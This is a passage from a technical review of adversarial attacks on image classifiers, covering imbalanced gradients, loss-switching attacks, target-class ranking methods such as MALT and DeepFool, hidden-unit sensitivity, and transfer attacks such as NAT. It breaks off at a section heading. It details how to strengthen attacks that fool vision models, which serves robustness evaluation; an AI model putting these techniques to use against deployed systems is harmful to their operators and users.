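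With the same number of steps, decomposition leaves Adv-Interp's accuracy 27 points lower than PGD does, but the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model only 0.3 points lower. MultiTargeted uses ten times as many runs and still leaves Adv-Interp at 61.22% accuracy. This fits the two-class example, where choosing the right rival isn't enough. Adding a single-logit stage to the class-by-class attack lowers Adv-Interp's accuracy to 37.59%.

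AutoAttack comes within two points of that attack on Bilateral, Adv-Interp, FeaScatter and Sense, and beats the two-run version of decomposition on all four. JARN-AT1 is an exception, where AutoAttack's figure is twice as high. So a strong evaluation would already have exposed the weakness of most of these defences without attacking any logit alone.

The 2023 revision covers 17 defences and applies a stricter test. Ma and colleagues count six of them as having imbalanced gradients, because decomposition brings their robust accuracy more than two points lower than the best other standalone attack does. Decomposition's lead nearly disappears against class-by-class attacks on the DLR loss. Those attacks use about 1,000 steps per image, roughly ten times as many as the untargeted ones, so decomposition's main advantage is that it achieves most of the same reduction in robust accuracy with less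 computation.

#### How much is due to larger steps?

Part of the gain in the table probably comes from larger steps rather than from attacking single logits. Decomposition's first stage used steps of 2ε, while PGD and MultiTargeted used steps of ε/4. When Ma and colleagues varied the first stage's initial step size from 2/255 to 20/255, larger steps clearly made the attack stronger. Auto-PGD also starts with steps of 2ε, which may help explain why its class-by-class version catches up. The 20-step test is better evidence that the choice of logit matters, because all four objectives used the same small step, but it can't show how many of the 27 points are due to that choice.

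Ordinary PGD fails even with more computation. After 100 restarts of 400 steps each (40,000 steps per image), Adv-Interp's accuracy was still 70.70% on a sample of 1,000 images, whereas 100-step decomposition reduced it to 45.07% on the full test set. Adding momentum made PGD slightly weaker on three of the four most imbalanced models.

#### Passing the usual checks

The four models also pass the standard tests for masked gradients. PGD beats a one-step attack on all of them, and it makes them misclassify every image when the perturbation can be any size. Transferred attacks from other models and the gradient-free SPSA attack both do worse than PGD. Sampling 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images that PGD had failed on found no adversarial examples. A defence can pass all these checks while PGD overstates its accuracy by 20 points or more, so passing them wouldn't show that the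 sensitivity-trained model is as robust as PGD suggests either.

SPSA can fail on such models because it estimates the slope of the same loss. When Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with the two-stage losses, its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on Adv-Interp and from 28.2% to 45.6% on FeaScatter. The models' gradients were usable, but the original loss was the wrong objective for the attack to maximize.

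### Label smoothing as a cause

Bilateral, FeaScatter and Adv-Interp all use label smoothing, so Ma and colleagues suspected it as a cause. They argue that training a model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes makes the wrong-class logits vary less with the input, so their gradients shrink and the true class's gradient dominates.

To test this, they trained the same architecture with and without strong label smoothing (a parameter of 0.5):

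| Training | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Normal, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 46.47% | 45.71% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing seems to raise the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy by almost five points under PGD, but lowers it by more than one point under decomposition. The imbalance ratio also rose with label smoothing, especially in the normally trained model. This agrees with what *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* found: switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss made no critical difference, since both losses contain the dominant term.

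Label smoothing can't be the only cause, because MMA, Sense and JARN-AT1 don't use it. Ma and colleagues suggest that MMA and Sense have an effect similar to label smoothing because they stop perturbing a training image once it reaches a set point, such as a true-class probability of 0.7 in Sense. JARN-AT1 trains the model's input gradients to look like natural images, which may suppress the gradients of the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of label smoothing, but not the effects of these other mechanisms.

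### Is it the single logit or the change of loss?

Decomposition changes its objective partway through a run, and the switch itself could help even if neither objective is a single logit. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) tested this in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* by switching between full losses. For example, their attack might take 50 steps on cross-entropy and then 50 on the margin loss, continuing from where the first 50 ended. They tried it on 25 defended models with a fixed step size and no restarts.

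On all 25 models, attacks that switched from cross-entropy to the margin loss or the DLR loss beat attacks that used either loss in the pair alone. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss gave robust accuracy an average of 1.05 points lower than using the better of those two losses alone. Switching between the margin loss and the DLR loss made almost no difference, presumably because they are so similar.

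How the attack combines the losses also matters. Starting with cross-entropy worked better than ending with it on every CIFAR-10 model. Two separate 50-step runs, one on each loss, were weaker than one run that switched between them. On one ResNet-50, for example, robust accuracy was 50.75% with separate runs and 50.29% with switching. A fixed weighted average of the two losses was weaker still, at 51.59% or 52.30% depending on the weights. The distance between successive steps jumps when the loss changes, which suggests that switching moves a stalled search to a new region.

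A three-stage version that used all three full losses beat decomposition on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, by an average of 0.15 points on those 13. Antoniou and colleagues therefore suggest that decomposition may work because it switches losses rather than because it rebalances the gradients.

This is a plausible explanation for their 15 models, but they didn't include Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Bilateral or Sense. On those four, Ma and colleagues' 20-step attack on the top rival's logit beat the margin loss without any switching. The second stage of decomposition, which uses the margin loss, also adds little on Adv-Interp. PGD flips 17.77% of all test images from right to wrong, the first stage alone flips 44.53%, and the two stages together flip 45.18%. Reversing the stages gives 43.17%, less than the first stage alone.

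Attacking a single logit is therefore most useful as a first stage or as a diagnostic. The first stage can move the input out of a region where the gradient of the full loss points the wrong way, and later steps on the margin loss can then turn a high rival logit into a misclassification. For diagnosis, an evaluator can check whether PGD is reliable by making a few short runs on separate terms of the loss. If raising the top rival's logit works better than the margin loss at the same step size, the model probably has imbalanced gradients. On a model without them, attacking a single logit throughout is weaker than attacking the full loss.

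Most leading defences don't seem badly affected. On the 29 top RobustBench models that Xie and colleagues tested, decomposition gave robust accuracies 0.7 to 2.0 points lower than 100-step PGD on the margin loss. Loss switching and a better step-size schedule could explain differences of that size.

### Later losses based on probabilities

Xie and colleagues' Probability Margin Attack keeps decomposition's two stages but replaces logits with probabilities. Its main loss is

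p_max − p_y

where p_max is the highest wrong-class probability. This loss has the same sign as the margin loss, but its gradient includes every class. For the logits (2, 1, 0) with the first class true, the weights on the three logit gradients are about −0.386, 0.348 and 0.038. Cross-entropy gives the third class more than a third of the second class's weight, and the margin loss gives it none. Here it gets about a ninth. As the top rival catches up with the true class, the third class's weight falls to zero, so the attack considers several rivals early on and concentrates on one near the decision boundary.

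In ordinary PGD, robust accuracy was 0.03 to 1.56 points lower with this loss than with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss. The gain was largest on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The full two-stage attack was up to 0.55 points stronger than decomposition and took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time.

The first stage targets a probability, which depends on all the logits, so it isn't really a single-logit attack. Xie and colleagues use one run of 100 steps, 25 of them in the first stage. If restarts are numbered from 1, as in their published algorithm, that run begins by lowering p_y. Sign steps that lower p_y are identical to sign steps on cross-entropy, so in that case the attack amounts to 25 steps on cross-entropy followed by 75 on the probability margin, which is close to what Antoniou and colleagues recommend.

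The same is true of Sequential Difference Maximization, a newer attack that Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) present in *SDM*. It first lowers the true class's probability, then increases a ratio, based on the probability margin, that is meant to reduce the probabilities of lower-ranked classes as well. A 100-step run makes two passes through five stages of ten steps each.

Liu and colleagues designed their attack to avoid the ranking error that Robey and colleagues constructed, and they show the error on a real image, where cross-entropy ranks a failed perturbation above a successful one. The failed perturbation gives the true class a probability of 30.25% and its strongest rival 20.24%, with a cross-entropy of 1.196. The successful one gives the true class 34.74% and its strongest rival 57.45%, with a lower cross-entropy of 1.057. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, PGD missed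 between 173 and 215 images on which a given comparison attack could fool the model. The new attack missed only 16 to 20 of them.

Most of the new attack's advantage over PGD comes from not relying on cross-entropy alone. On four defended ResNet-34 models for CIFAR-10, with 500 steps for each attack, the average success rate was 49.3% for PGD on cross-entropy, 52.5% for a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 54.3% for the new attack. But neither Liu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested the four highly imbalanced models, where a first stage that lowers the true class's probability would begin in the direction that made PGD fail. An evaluator who suspects imbalanced gradients should therefore add at least one run that starts by raising the top rival class's logit.

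## How are targets ranked, and how much does the ranking matter?

If an attacker can try every target, ranking them only saves time. On CIFAR-10, nine runs cover all the rival classes in any order. On ImageNet, nine runs leave 990 classes untried, and sixteen runs against VGG-19's 512 last-layer features leave 496 untried, so whether the attack finds an error can depend on the ranking. Ranking classes by their logits already works well, and the best-founded alternative has fooled at most seven more images in 10,000. Rankings of hidden units are much less reliable.

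### Ranking classes by logit

The simplest ranking orders the wrong classes by logit, highest first. It takes one forward pass, and both AutoAttack and the shortened version of MultiTargeted use it.

An attack aimed at a poorly chosen class can succeed less often than one with no target. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) tested two black-box attacks, SimBA and Square Attack, on a normally trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Both attacks test small changes to the image and keep the ones that help. When the goal was only to lower the true class's probability, SimBA succeeded on 43% of 100 images and Square Attack on 81%. When the target was a random wrong class, the rates were 14% and 53%.

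Tariolle and Yger propose running the attack without a target for a few steps, then targeting whichever rival class is ahead. This raised the success rates to 70% and 94%. In longer runs, targeting the clean image's strongest rival from the start did nearly as well. SimBA succeeded 79% of the time with this method and 80% with theirs, while Square Attack succeeded 96% of the time with either. The choice of target made no significant difference on two adversarially trained models. Committing to a target also didn't help Square Attack when it used the margin loss, which already follows the strongest rival.

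*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that when an attack must produce a chosen label, some target classes need substantially larger perturbations than others.

#### How many classes are enough?

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, measured how much an attack's success rate falls if it stops before trying every wrong class. Their attack maximizes one logit difference at a time, starting with the most probable wrong class, and stops at the first success. The table gives its success rate as a share of the rate it reaches when it can try every wrong class. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

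| Dataset | Rival classes | Top 3 only | Top 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 99.13% | 99.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 99.49% | 99.82% |
| SVHN | 9 | 98.78% | 99.67% |

These shares seem slightly inflated because they appear to include images the model misclassified before the attack. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 46.69% with three targets and 46.21% with nine. If all errors are counted, the error rate with three targets is 99.1% of the rate with nine (53.31/53.79), close to the figure in the table. The 0.48-point difference is about as large as MultiTargeted's lead over PGD on Mądry and colleagues' model, so an evaluator who stops after three classes could lose most of the benefit of attacking class by class.

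Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the classes by their probabilities on attacked images instead of clean ones, which helped only a little. In Tariolle and Yger's longer runs, taking five untargeted steps before choosing the target raised Square Attack's success from 96% to 99%, a difference of three images in a sample of 100.

Recent evaluations still rely on the logit order. Scionis and colleagues, for example, don't let their algorithm use more computation on a class than on the one ranked just above it. Given 12,000 passes, the algorithm used 5,200 on targeted runs under the L0 norm, which counts changed values, and none under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes. It couldn't give the fifth class more passes than the fourth, even if that would work better. The results therefore show when targeted runs are worth the computation, but not whether the logit order is the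 best one.

### Distance over speed

The logit gap measures how far a rival class's logit is below the predicted class's, but not how quickly a perturbation can close that gap. A linear model gives a way to combine the gap with the rate at which it closes.

Let each logit be z_c = w_c · x + b_c. A perturbation δ changes the gap between rival t and the true class y by (w_t − w_y) · δ. For a tie, this change has to equal the rival's deficit:

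(w_t − w_y) · δ = z_y − z_t

Among all perturbations of the same L2 length, the one that points along w_t − w_y closes the gap fastest. The left side is then ‖w_t − w_y‖₂ times the length of δ, so the shortest perturbation that produces a tie has length

d_t = (z_y − z_t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖₂

Melamed and colleagues call the numerator the distance and the denominator the speed. The best target is the class with the smallest ratio. In a deep network, the difference between the two logits' gradients, ∇z_t − ∇z_y, replaces w_t − w_y.

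The two rankings disagree in the earlier three-class example, where the logits are 2, 1 + x and −2.6x and the clean input is x = 0:

| Rival | Deficit | Speed | Deficit / speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Class 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.77 |

Class 1 has the higher logit, but x has to move less to reach class 2. The budget of 0.8 is enough to reach class 2 but not class 1. An attacker with time for only one run would therefore fail if they ranked targets by logit and succeed if they ranked them by the ratio.

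The class ratio and the Δ-value of a hidden unit both divide a distance by a speed. The class ratio uses speed per unit of change in the input, so it estimates the size of the perturbation the attacker needs. The Δ-value can't estimate this because it uses speed per unit of change in one feature, which leaves out how strongly that feature responds to pixels.

#### The norm changes the ranking

Under an L∞ budget, the L1 norm of the gradient difference is the right measure of speed, not the L2 norm. Every pixel can move by ε in whichever direction helps, so the gap can close by up to ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is that L1 norm.

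Suppose two rivals are both behind by 1 on a two-pixel image:

| Rival | Gradient difference | Ratio with L2 norm | Ratio with L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B | (2, 2) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

A ranks higher by the L2 ratio and B by the L1 ratio. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, A can gain at most 0.9 and stays behind the true class, while B can gain 1.2 and overtake it. B gains more because an L∞ budget lets the attacker change both pixels by the full 0.3.

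### DeepFool: a new ranking at every step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derived both versions of the ratio for an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It works like this:

1. Compute all the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Find the rival class with the smallest ratio.
3. Take the shortest step that would produce a tie with that class if the model were linear.
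4. Repeat until the label changes.

The search often ends on the boundary between two classes, so the attack finally enlarges the whole perturbation by 2%. In the three-class example, the attack picks class 2 and moves to x = −0.769, where class 2 ties with the true class. The extra 2% moves x to −0.785, where class 2 has a logit of 2.04 and the true class has 2.

One step is enough there because the model is linear. In a deep network the gradients change as the input moves, so DeepFool ranks the classes again at each new point. It can then switch to a class that has become easier to reach, but each step needs a separate gradient for every class. The method is greedy: it always moves toward the class that currently looks closest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

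On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 length of 3.0% of the image's length, compared with 13% for FGSM and 3.9% for a much slower optimisation method by Szegedy and colleagues. By this measure, DeepFool is a good minimum-perturbation attack, but these results don't isolate the effect of its ranking. Doing so would require comparing DeepFool with a version that makes the same kind of step towards the class with the highest logit.

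The untargeted version of FAB also picks a class by this ratio at each step, unlike the targeted version in AutoAttack.

### MALT: one ranking before the attack

Melamed and colleagues use the ratio to choose targets once, at the clean image. Their method, MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and computes a gradient for each. It ranks them by distance over speed, then attacks the top nine one at a time, using Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, until an attack succeeds.

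The printed score subtracts the top class's logit from the rival's, so every score is negative and the best target has the score closest to zero. In the three-class example, the scores are −1.0 and −0.77. The paper's lemma for linear models selects the class with the minimum score. Read literally, this rule would wrongly select class 1. DeepFool's formula avoids this problem by using absolute values.

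Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on defended ImageNet models, using an L∞ budget of 4/255. The last column converts the difference in robust accuracy into images, out of a test set of 5,000:

| Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 |
| Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 |
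| ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 |

On four CIFAR-100 models with a budget of 8/255, MALT's gains were 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 percentage points, or at most seven images in 10,000. MALT also succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on ImageNet it took about a fifth of the time.

#### How much of the gain comes from the ranking?

The gains above may understate how much the ratio ranking improves targeted Auto-PGD on its own, because AutoAttack also runs three other attacks, which may find some of the errors that the logit ranking misses. In a more direct comparison, using Auto-PGD with each ranking on Swin-L, the ratio's top-ranked target succeeded more often than the logits' did, and its nine targets together fooled more images.

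Some useful targets are far down the logit ranking. On two ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed, but MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits.

Two runs of Auto-PGD don't always fool the same images, so random variation could produce differences as small as these. For CIFAR-100, Melamed and colleagues therefore counted a gain only if MALT's target was outside the top nine by logit. This makes it more likely that the extra successes came from the ranking than from a lucky run.

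When MALT considered all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the top 100, Swin-L's robust accuracy stayed at 59.84%. This supports limiting the candidates to 100, but the attack still ran against only nine classes. Attacking all 999 other classes would show how many vulnerable classes both rankings miss.

The choice of attack matters more than the choice between these two rankings. When Melamed and colleagues combined MALT's ranking with targeted FAB instead of Auto-PGD, Swin-L's robust accuracy was 60.64%. The attack succeeded on 40 fewer images than with Auto-PGD, whereas MALT succeeded on three more images than AutoAttack.

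The choice of loss can also matter more than the ranking. On one CIFAR-10 model, Gao and colleagues found that 20-step PGD fooled the model on 5,219 of 10,000 images with plain logit differences and 5,078 with the targeted DLR loss. This gap of 141 images may be smaller with Auto-PGD, which uses longer runs and a changing step size. Still, MALT uses the DLR loss, so its ranking is worth testing with plain logit differences.

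### Are deep networks linear enough for this?

MALT measures each class's speed at the clean image, so its ranking is useful only if the order of the ratios stays the same until the attack reaches another class. The "mesoscopic" scale in its name is the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues argue that networks are almost linear at this scale, even though they are far from linear over longer distances.

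They measured how much a gradient changes when the image moves by v:

α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖

A perfectly linear model has an α of zero. In one defended CIFAR-100 model and one defended ImageNet model, α was very small in random directions. It was larger in the gradient direction because small changes in the slope accumulate, and this direction is more relevant to an attack. The average α in the gradient direction was nearly the same for both models, even though ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many input values as CIFAR-100 images. In other examples, the logits stayed close to a straight-line prediction all the way from the clean image to the adversarial one.

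The evidence is weaker for the images where the ranking matters most. The logits changed less linearly on the ImageNet image whose 52nd-ranked class MALT attacked successfully. Melamed and colleagues suspect that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack, which would also explain why α varied widely between images. MALT still succeeded on this image, so the ranking can work without close linearity. For example, if the slopes of all the logit differences halved along the way, the classes would stay in the same order.

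Melamed and colleagues also prove near-linearity for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input. In directions perpendicular to this subspace, the gradient changes little compared with its size. Earlier work had shown that adversarial perturbations exist in these directions.

The proof covers a network very different from the models in the experiments. It assumes a smooth activation function, training that changes only the first layer, and a single output, which leaves no rival classes to rank. The measurements on real models therefore support MALT better than the theorem does. The count of successes by rank is stronger evidence still, because it tests the ranking directly.

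### Ranking hidden units

For hidden units, "sensitive" has two meanings. Suri and Evans use it for units with low Δ-values. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, instead call a unit sensitive if its output changes a lot under attack. Their measure is the average size of that change over many images:

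σ_i = average of |h_i(x) − h_i(x′)|

where x′ is the attacked version of x. For a channel, they also average over all the positions in its map.

These measures can give different rankings, and neither necessarily finds the unit that is easiest to exploit:

| Unit | Change needed (Δ) | Change under attack (σ) | Share of Δ covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| B | 1.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| C | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |

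The Δ-value ranks B first, while Zhang and colleagues' measure ranks A first. But C comes closest to flipping the label by itself, if its change is in the right direction. A combination of the two measures would resemble the class ratio, since it would account for both how far the unit has to move and how easily it moves. Suri's code does something similar by dividing Δ by the feature's standard deviation, although ordinary variation between images isn't the same as movement under attack.

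The Δ-value can be computed without attacking the model, but it has a simple formula only in the last layer. The measure of Zhang and colleagues works in any layer, but it requires attacking the model first, so its results depend on the attack as well as the model. When they ran PGD attacks toward ten different labels, the most sensitive units were similar across labels in the early layers but differed considerably in the later ones. So a ranking from one attack may not hold for another, especially near the output.

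#### What tests of Zhang and colleagues' ranking show

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the most sensitive units, those that change most, also contribute most to the wrong label. They defined a last-layer feature's contribution as its value on the attacked image times its weight on the target class. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between sensitivity and contribution averaged 0.428 over the ten classes and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the correlation was above 0.40 for more than half the classes.

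This relationship is moderate and comes from attacks that had already succeeded. It shows that a full attack tends to move the units that feed its target logit, but doesn't show that attacking any one of them would succeed. The contribution score also ignores the true class. If a feature adds a lot to the target logit but even more to the true logit, raising it helps the classifier stay correct.

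In a second test, they multiplied the outputs of the 10% most sensitive units by a factor below 1. At 0.95, clean accuracy was about the same as when they weakened an equal number of less sensitive units, and robustness was better. At around 0.7, the model with weakened sensitive units could no longer classify clean images properly, while the comparison model still could. So the units that move most under attack carry information that the classifier needs. The result at 0.95 suggests that these units also matter for robustness, but they didn't test whether the units are good individual targets.

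#### What tests of the Δ ranking show

Suri and Evans tested their ranking more directly by ordering the 512 last-layer features of a VGG-19 by Δ-value for each image, then attacking them one at a time with an L∞ budget of 8/255. On both adversarially trained models, the attack success rate fell as Δ rose, up to about the 400th unit. The remaining features had almost no variance and showed no clear pattern.

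This is the best evidence that Δ is informative, since the success rate of each attack is exactly what the ranking should predict. But Suri and Evans report the trend only for the adversarially trained models. On the standard model, their results for groups of units suggest that the order near the top hardly matters:

| Units tried, L2 attack | Standard model | L2 adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
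| 1 | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 31.8% |

Attacks on the four top-ranked units fooled the standard model on 71.7% of images. Attacks on the next four fooled it on 76% of the remaining images (21.4 of 28.3 percentage points), a slightly higher rate even though those images should have been harder. If the ranking were precise, the units ranked fifth to eighth would have done worse.

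On the adversarially trained model, attacking the next four units added only 5.4 points to the success rate. This fits the downward trend in the success curve, though it could also mean that few images were left that any attack could fool. For both models, attacking only the first unit succeeded about a third as often as attacking all sixteen, whereas in Gao and colleagues' tests, attacking the top three classes succeeded nearly as often as a full search. An attacker should therefore try many units rather than rely on the first.

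#### Removing the sensitive units

Suri and Evans found that no amount of pruning improved robustness while keeping the model useful, which suggests that low-Δ units are not mainly weak points. They ranked features by their average Δ-value over the training images. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered clean accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the features, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference to either.

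The formula for Δ helps explain these results. A feature has a low Δ-value when its weights differ strongly between classes, which also makes it useful for telling those classes apart. Features with almost no variance are easy to remove because they contribute nearly the same amount for every image. The pruning test therefore shows that low-Δ features matter to the classifier, but it provides little evidence about whether they are the best targets for an attack. It also uses one average ranking for all images, while the attack makes a new ranking for each image. An attacker has to attack a unit to find out whether it is a good target, which is why Nakka and Alahi rank channels by trial runs.

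## Do attacks on single middle-layer units fool other models?

An attack that disturbs one channel in a middle layer of VGG16 can fool many other image classifiers, and it does so more often than similar attacks that disturb the whole layer. The main evidence comes from Nakka and Alahi, whose method, NAT, changed an average of 84.0% of predictions on 16 other convolutional networks, compared with 71.5% for the best earlier attack they tested. The earlier attacks target a whole layer or the final loss and, like NAT, work without the gradients of the models they are trying to fool. The figures therefore don't measure how single-unit attacks compare with white-box PGD, which uses those gradients.

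### How attacks transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial image on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the target. Under the strict definition in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker can't see the target's weights or gradients and doesn't query the target while building the image.

Success on the surrogate is a poor guide to success elsewhere. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built attacks on a ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and measured how often several models misclassified the results:

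| Attack on the final loss | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |

The ten-step attack, which is essentially PGD without a random start, fools the surrogate twice as often as FGSM but fools VGG-16 much less often. This is likely because the extra steps overfit to the surrogate, exploiting details that other models don't share. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) gave this explanation and proposed adjusting a finished adversarial image according to its effect on a middle layer.

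Attacks transfer because different models learn similar features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace transfer to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. If two directions of length 1 have an overlap (dot product) of 0.5, activating the first concept by 4 also raises the network's reading of the second by 2. An attacker can use such side effects to raise the wrong class's score, and the same perturbation should work on any model with the same overlaps. In small synthetic networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature arrangements became more alike.

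### Does attacking a middle layer help?

Attacking a middle layer can improve transfer, but the benefit depends on which features the attack changes. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the momentum attack on the final loss has an average success rate of 38.3% across 13 models, including the surrogate and five defences. NAA, which weights every unit in a middle layer by its estimated contribution to the output, averages 40.5%. BFA, which is designed to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other models share, averages about 71%.

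The results are also mixed when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In Wang and colleagues' averages, an attack that simply raises the target class's logit for 300 steps succeeds 14.8% of the time. One that adjusts the image in a middle layer succeeds 13.3% of the time, while another that mixes in features from clean images reaches 37.7%. These averages don't quite support their conclusion that attacks on middle-layer features consistently transfer better than attacks on logits.

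### One generator for each channel

NAT builds on LTP, an earlier attack that trains a generator network to disturb a whole layer. LTP's generator learns to maximise

‖f(x) − f(x_a)‖₂²

where f(x) holds all the layer's values for the clean image x, and x_a is the attacked image. When Nakka and Alahi examined LTP's effect on VGG16, they found that it left 424 of the layer's 512 channels, or 83%, largely unaffected. The eight channels that changed most all responded to similar circular textures, and LTP drew circular patterns on every image.

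The squared distance may encourage this concentration. Moving one value by 10 adds 100 to the objective, while moving ten values by 3 each adds only 90. A generator can therefore achieve a high objective by finding a few channels that are easy to move a long way.

NAT keeps LTP's layer and squared distance but trains a separate generator for each channel j, maximising

‖f_j(x) − f_j(x_a)‖₂²

The objective doesn't specify a direction for the change, a wrong class or an amount that should flip the label, unlike the Δ-value attack on last-layer features. Nakka and Alahi find good channels by trial:

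1. Train all 512 generators on about 3% of the ImageNet training set, for 15 minutes each.
2. Try the results on a held-out model, DenseNet121, and keep the 40 generators that fool it most often.
3. Train those 40 on the full training set.
4. Attack the targets with one generator at a time, in the order set by the short trials.

### Results on 41 models

The test used 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The targets included transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and hybrid or efficient designs. The table gives the average share of images whose predicted label changed:

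| Targets | Best baseline, 1 query | NAT, 1 query | NAT, 10 queries | NAT, 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 71.5% (LTP) | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% (BIA) | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 35.4% (LTP) | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

BIA also attacks a whole layer, changing the direction of the layer's output rather than its distance from the original. The other two baselines, GAP and CDA, train their generators on versions of cross-entropy. With a single query, NAT beat all four baselines on 38 of the 41 models. The exceptions were AlexNet and two vision transformers. A single query still fails on three quarters of images when the target is a transformer.

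Nakka and Alahi also attacked nine models trained to recognise types of birds, aircraft and cars. This is useful because, as *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) points out, most transfer tests assume that the attacker knows the target's training data and labels. NAT lowered average accuracy on the nine models from 90.8% to 40.9% with one query. The best baseline, FACL, which also works on image frequencies, lowered it to 44.1%. NAT was the strongest attack on only five of the nine models, so its lead is less consistent here than on ImageNet.

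### Was the comparison fair?

The one-query comparison is reasonably fair, but the 10- and 40-query results have no matching baseline. NAT counts as successful if any of its attempts works, while each baseline had only one attempt. Nakka and Alahi could have given LTP ten generators trained from different random starts or on different layers. Even trying the four existing baselines in turn would have made a useful four-query comparison.

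NAT's generators target different concepts but often succeed on the same images, so the extra queries also help less than independent attempts would. Ten independent attempts that each fooled a transformer on 25% of images would together succeed on about 94%, while NAT reached 44.9%.

DenseNet121 is both the held-out model and one of the convolutional targets, but this overlap doesn't explain NAT's lead. Without DenseNet121, NAT averages 83.6% and LTP 70.6%, a gap of 13.0 points instead of 12.5.

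Access to a held-out model does matter for a single query. When Nakka and Alahi ranked the channels using only the surrogate, VGG16, channel 329 came first. Its fully trained generator fooled the convolutional targets on 78.1% of images, about 6.6 points more than LTP. Roughly half of NAT's lead over LTP on these models therefore depends on using a second model to choose the channel. Nearly all 512 generators fooled VGG16 often, so it is hard to tell from VGG16 alone which ones will transfer.

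The LTP and BIA baselines also had some help from held-out models, which their designers used to choose a layer. But an attacker with a second model could also build the attack on both models at once. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the momentum attack fooled Swin, a transformer, 28.1% of the time when built on ResNet-50 alone and 65.3% of the time when built on four convolutional surrogates together. Nakka and Alahi didn't compare NAT with an attack built on several models.

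With 40 queries, the choice of held-out model makes little difference. Ranking with VGG16 instead of DenseNet121 lowered the success rate by 0.6 points on the convolutional models and about two points on the transformers.

### How well did the short trials rank the channels?

The short trials gave a useful but imperfect ranking. These averages, calculated from the results for individual generators in Nakka and Alahi's supplement, cover all 41 target models:

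| Rank after the short trial | Average success rate of one generator |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 56.2% |
| 11–20 | 51.9% |
| 21–30 | 49.8% |
| 31–40 | 47.2% |

The steady decline suggests that a generator's performance after 15 minutes of training predicts a lot about its final performance. Different held-out models also agree on many channels. The top 40 channels chosen with ResNet152 include 32 from DenseNet121's list, and both lists rank channel 250 first. VGG16's list shares 20 channels with DenseNet121's, compared with about three expected by chance.

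The best generator attacks channel 391, which ranked sixth. It averages 64.4%, compared with 60.6% for top-ranked channel 250. The gap is over four points in the supplement's text but 3.7 in its table. Channel 391 is best for about half of the targets.

Most of the selected channels also beat LTP, which disturbs the whole layer. Based on the per-model results, LTP averages about 46% across all 41 models, and 33 of the 40 generators exceed that average (Nakka and Alahi count 37). These channels are the best 40 of 512, so the results don't show that a randomly chosen channel would beat LTP.

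#### What the search costs

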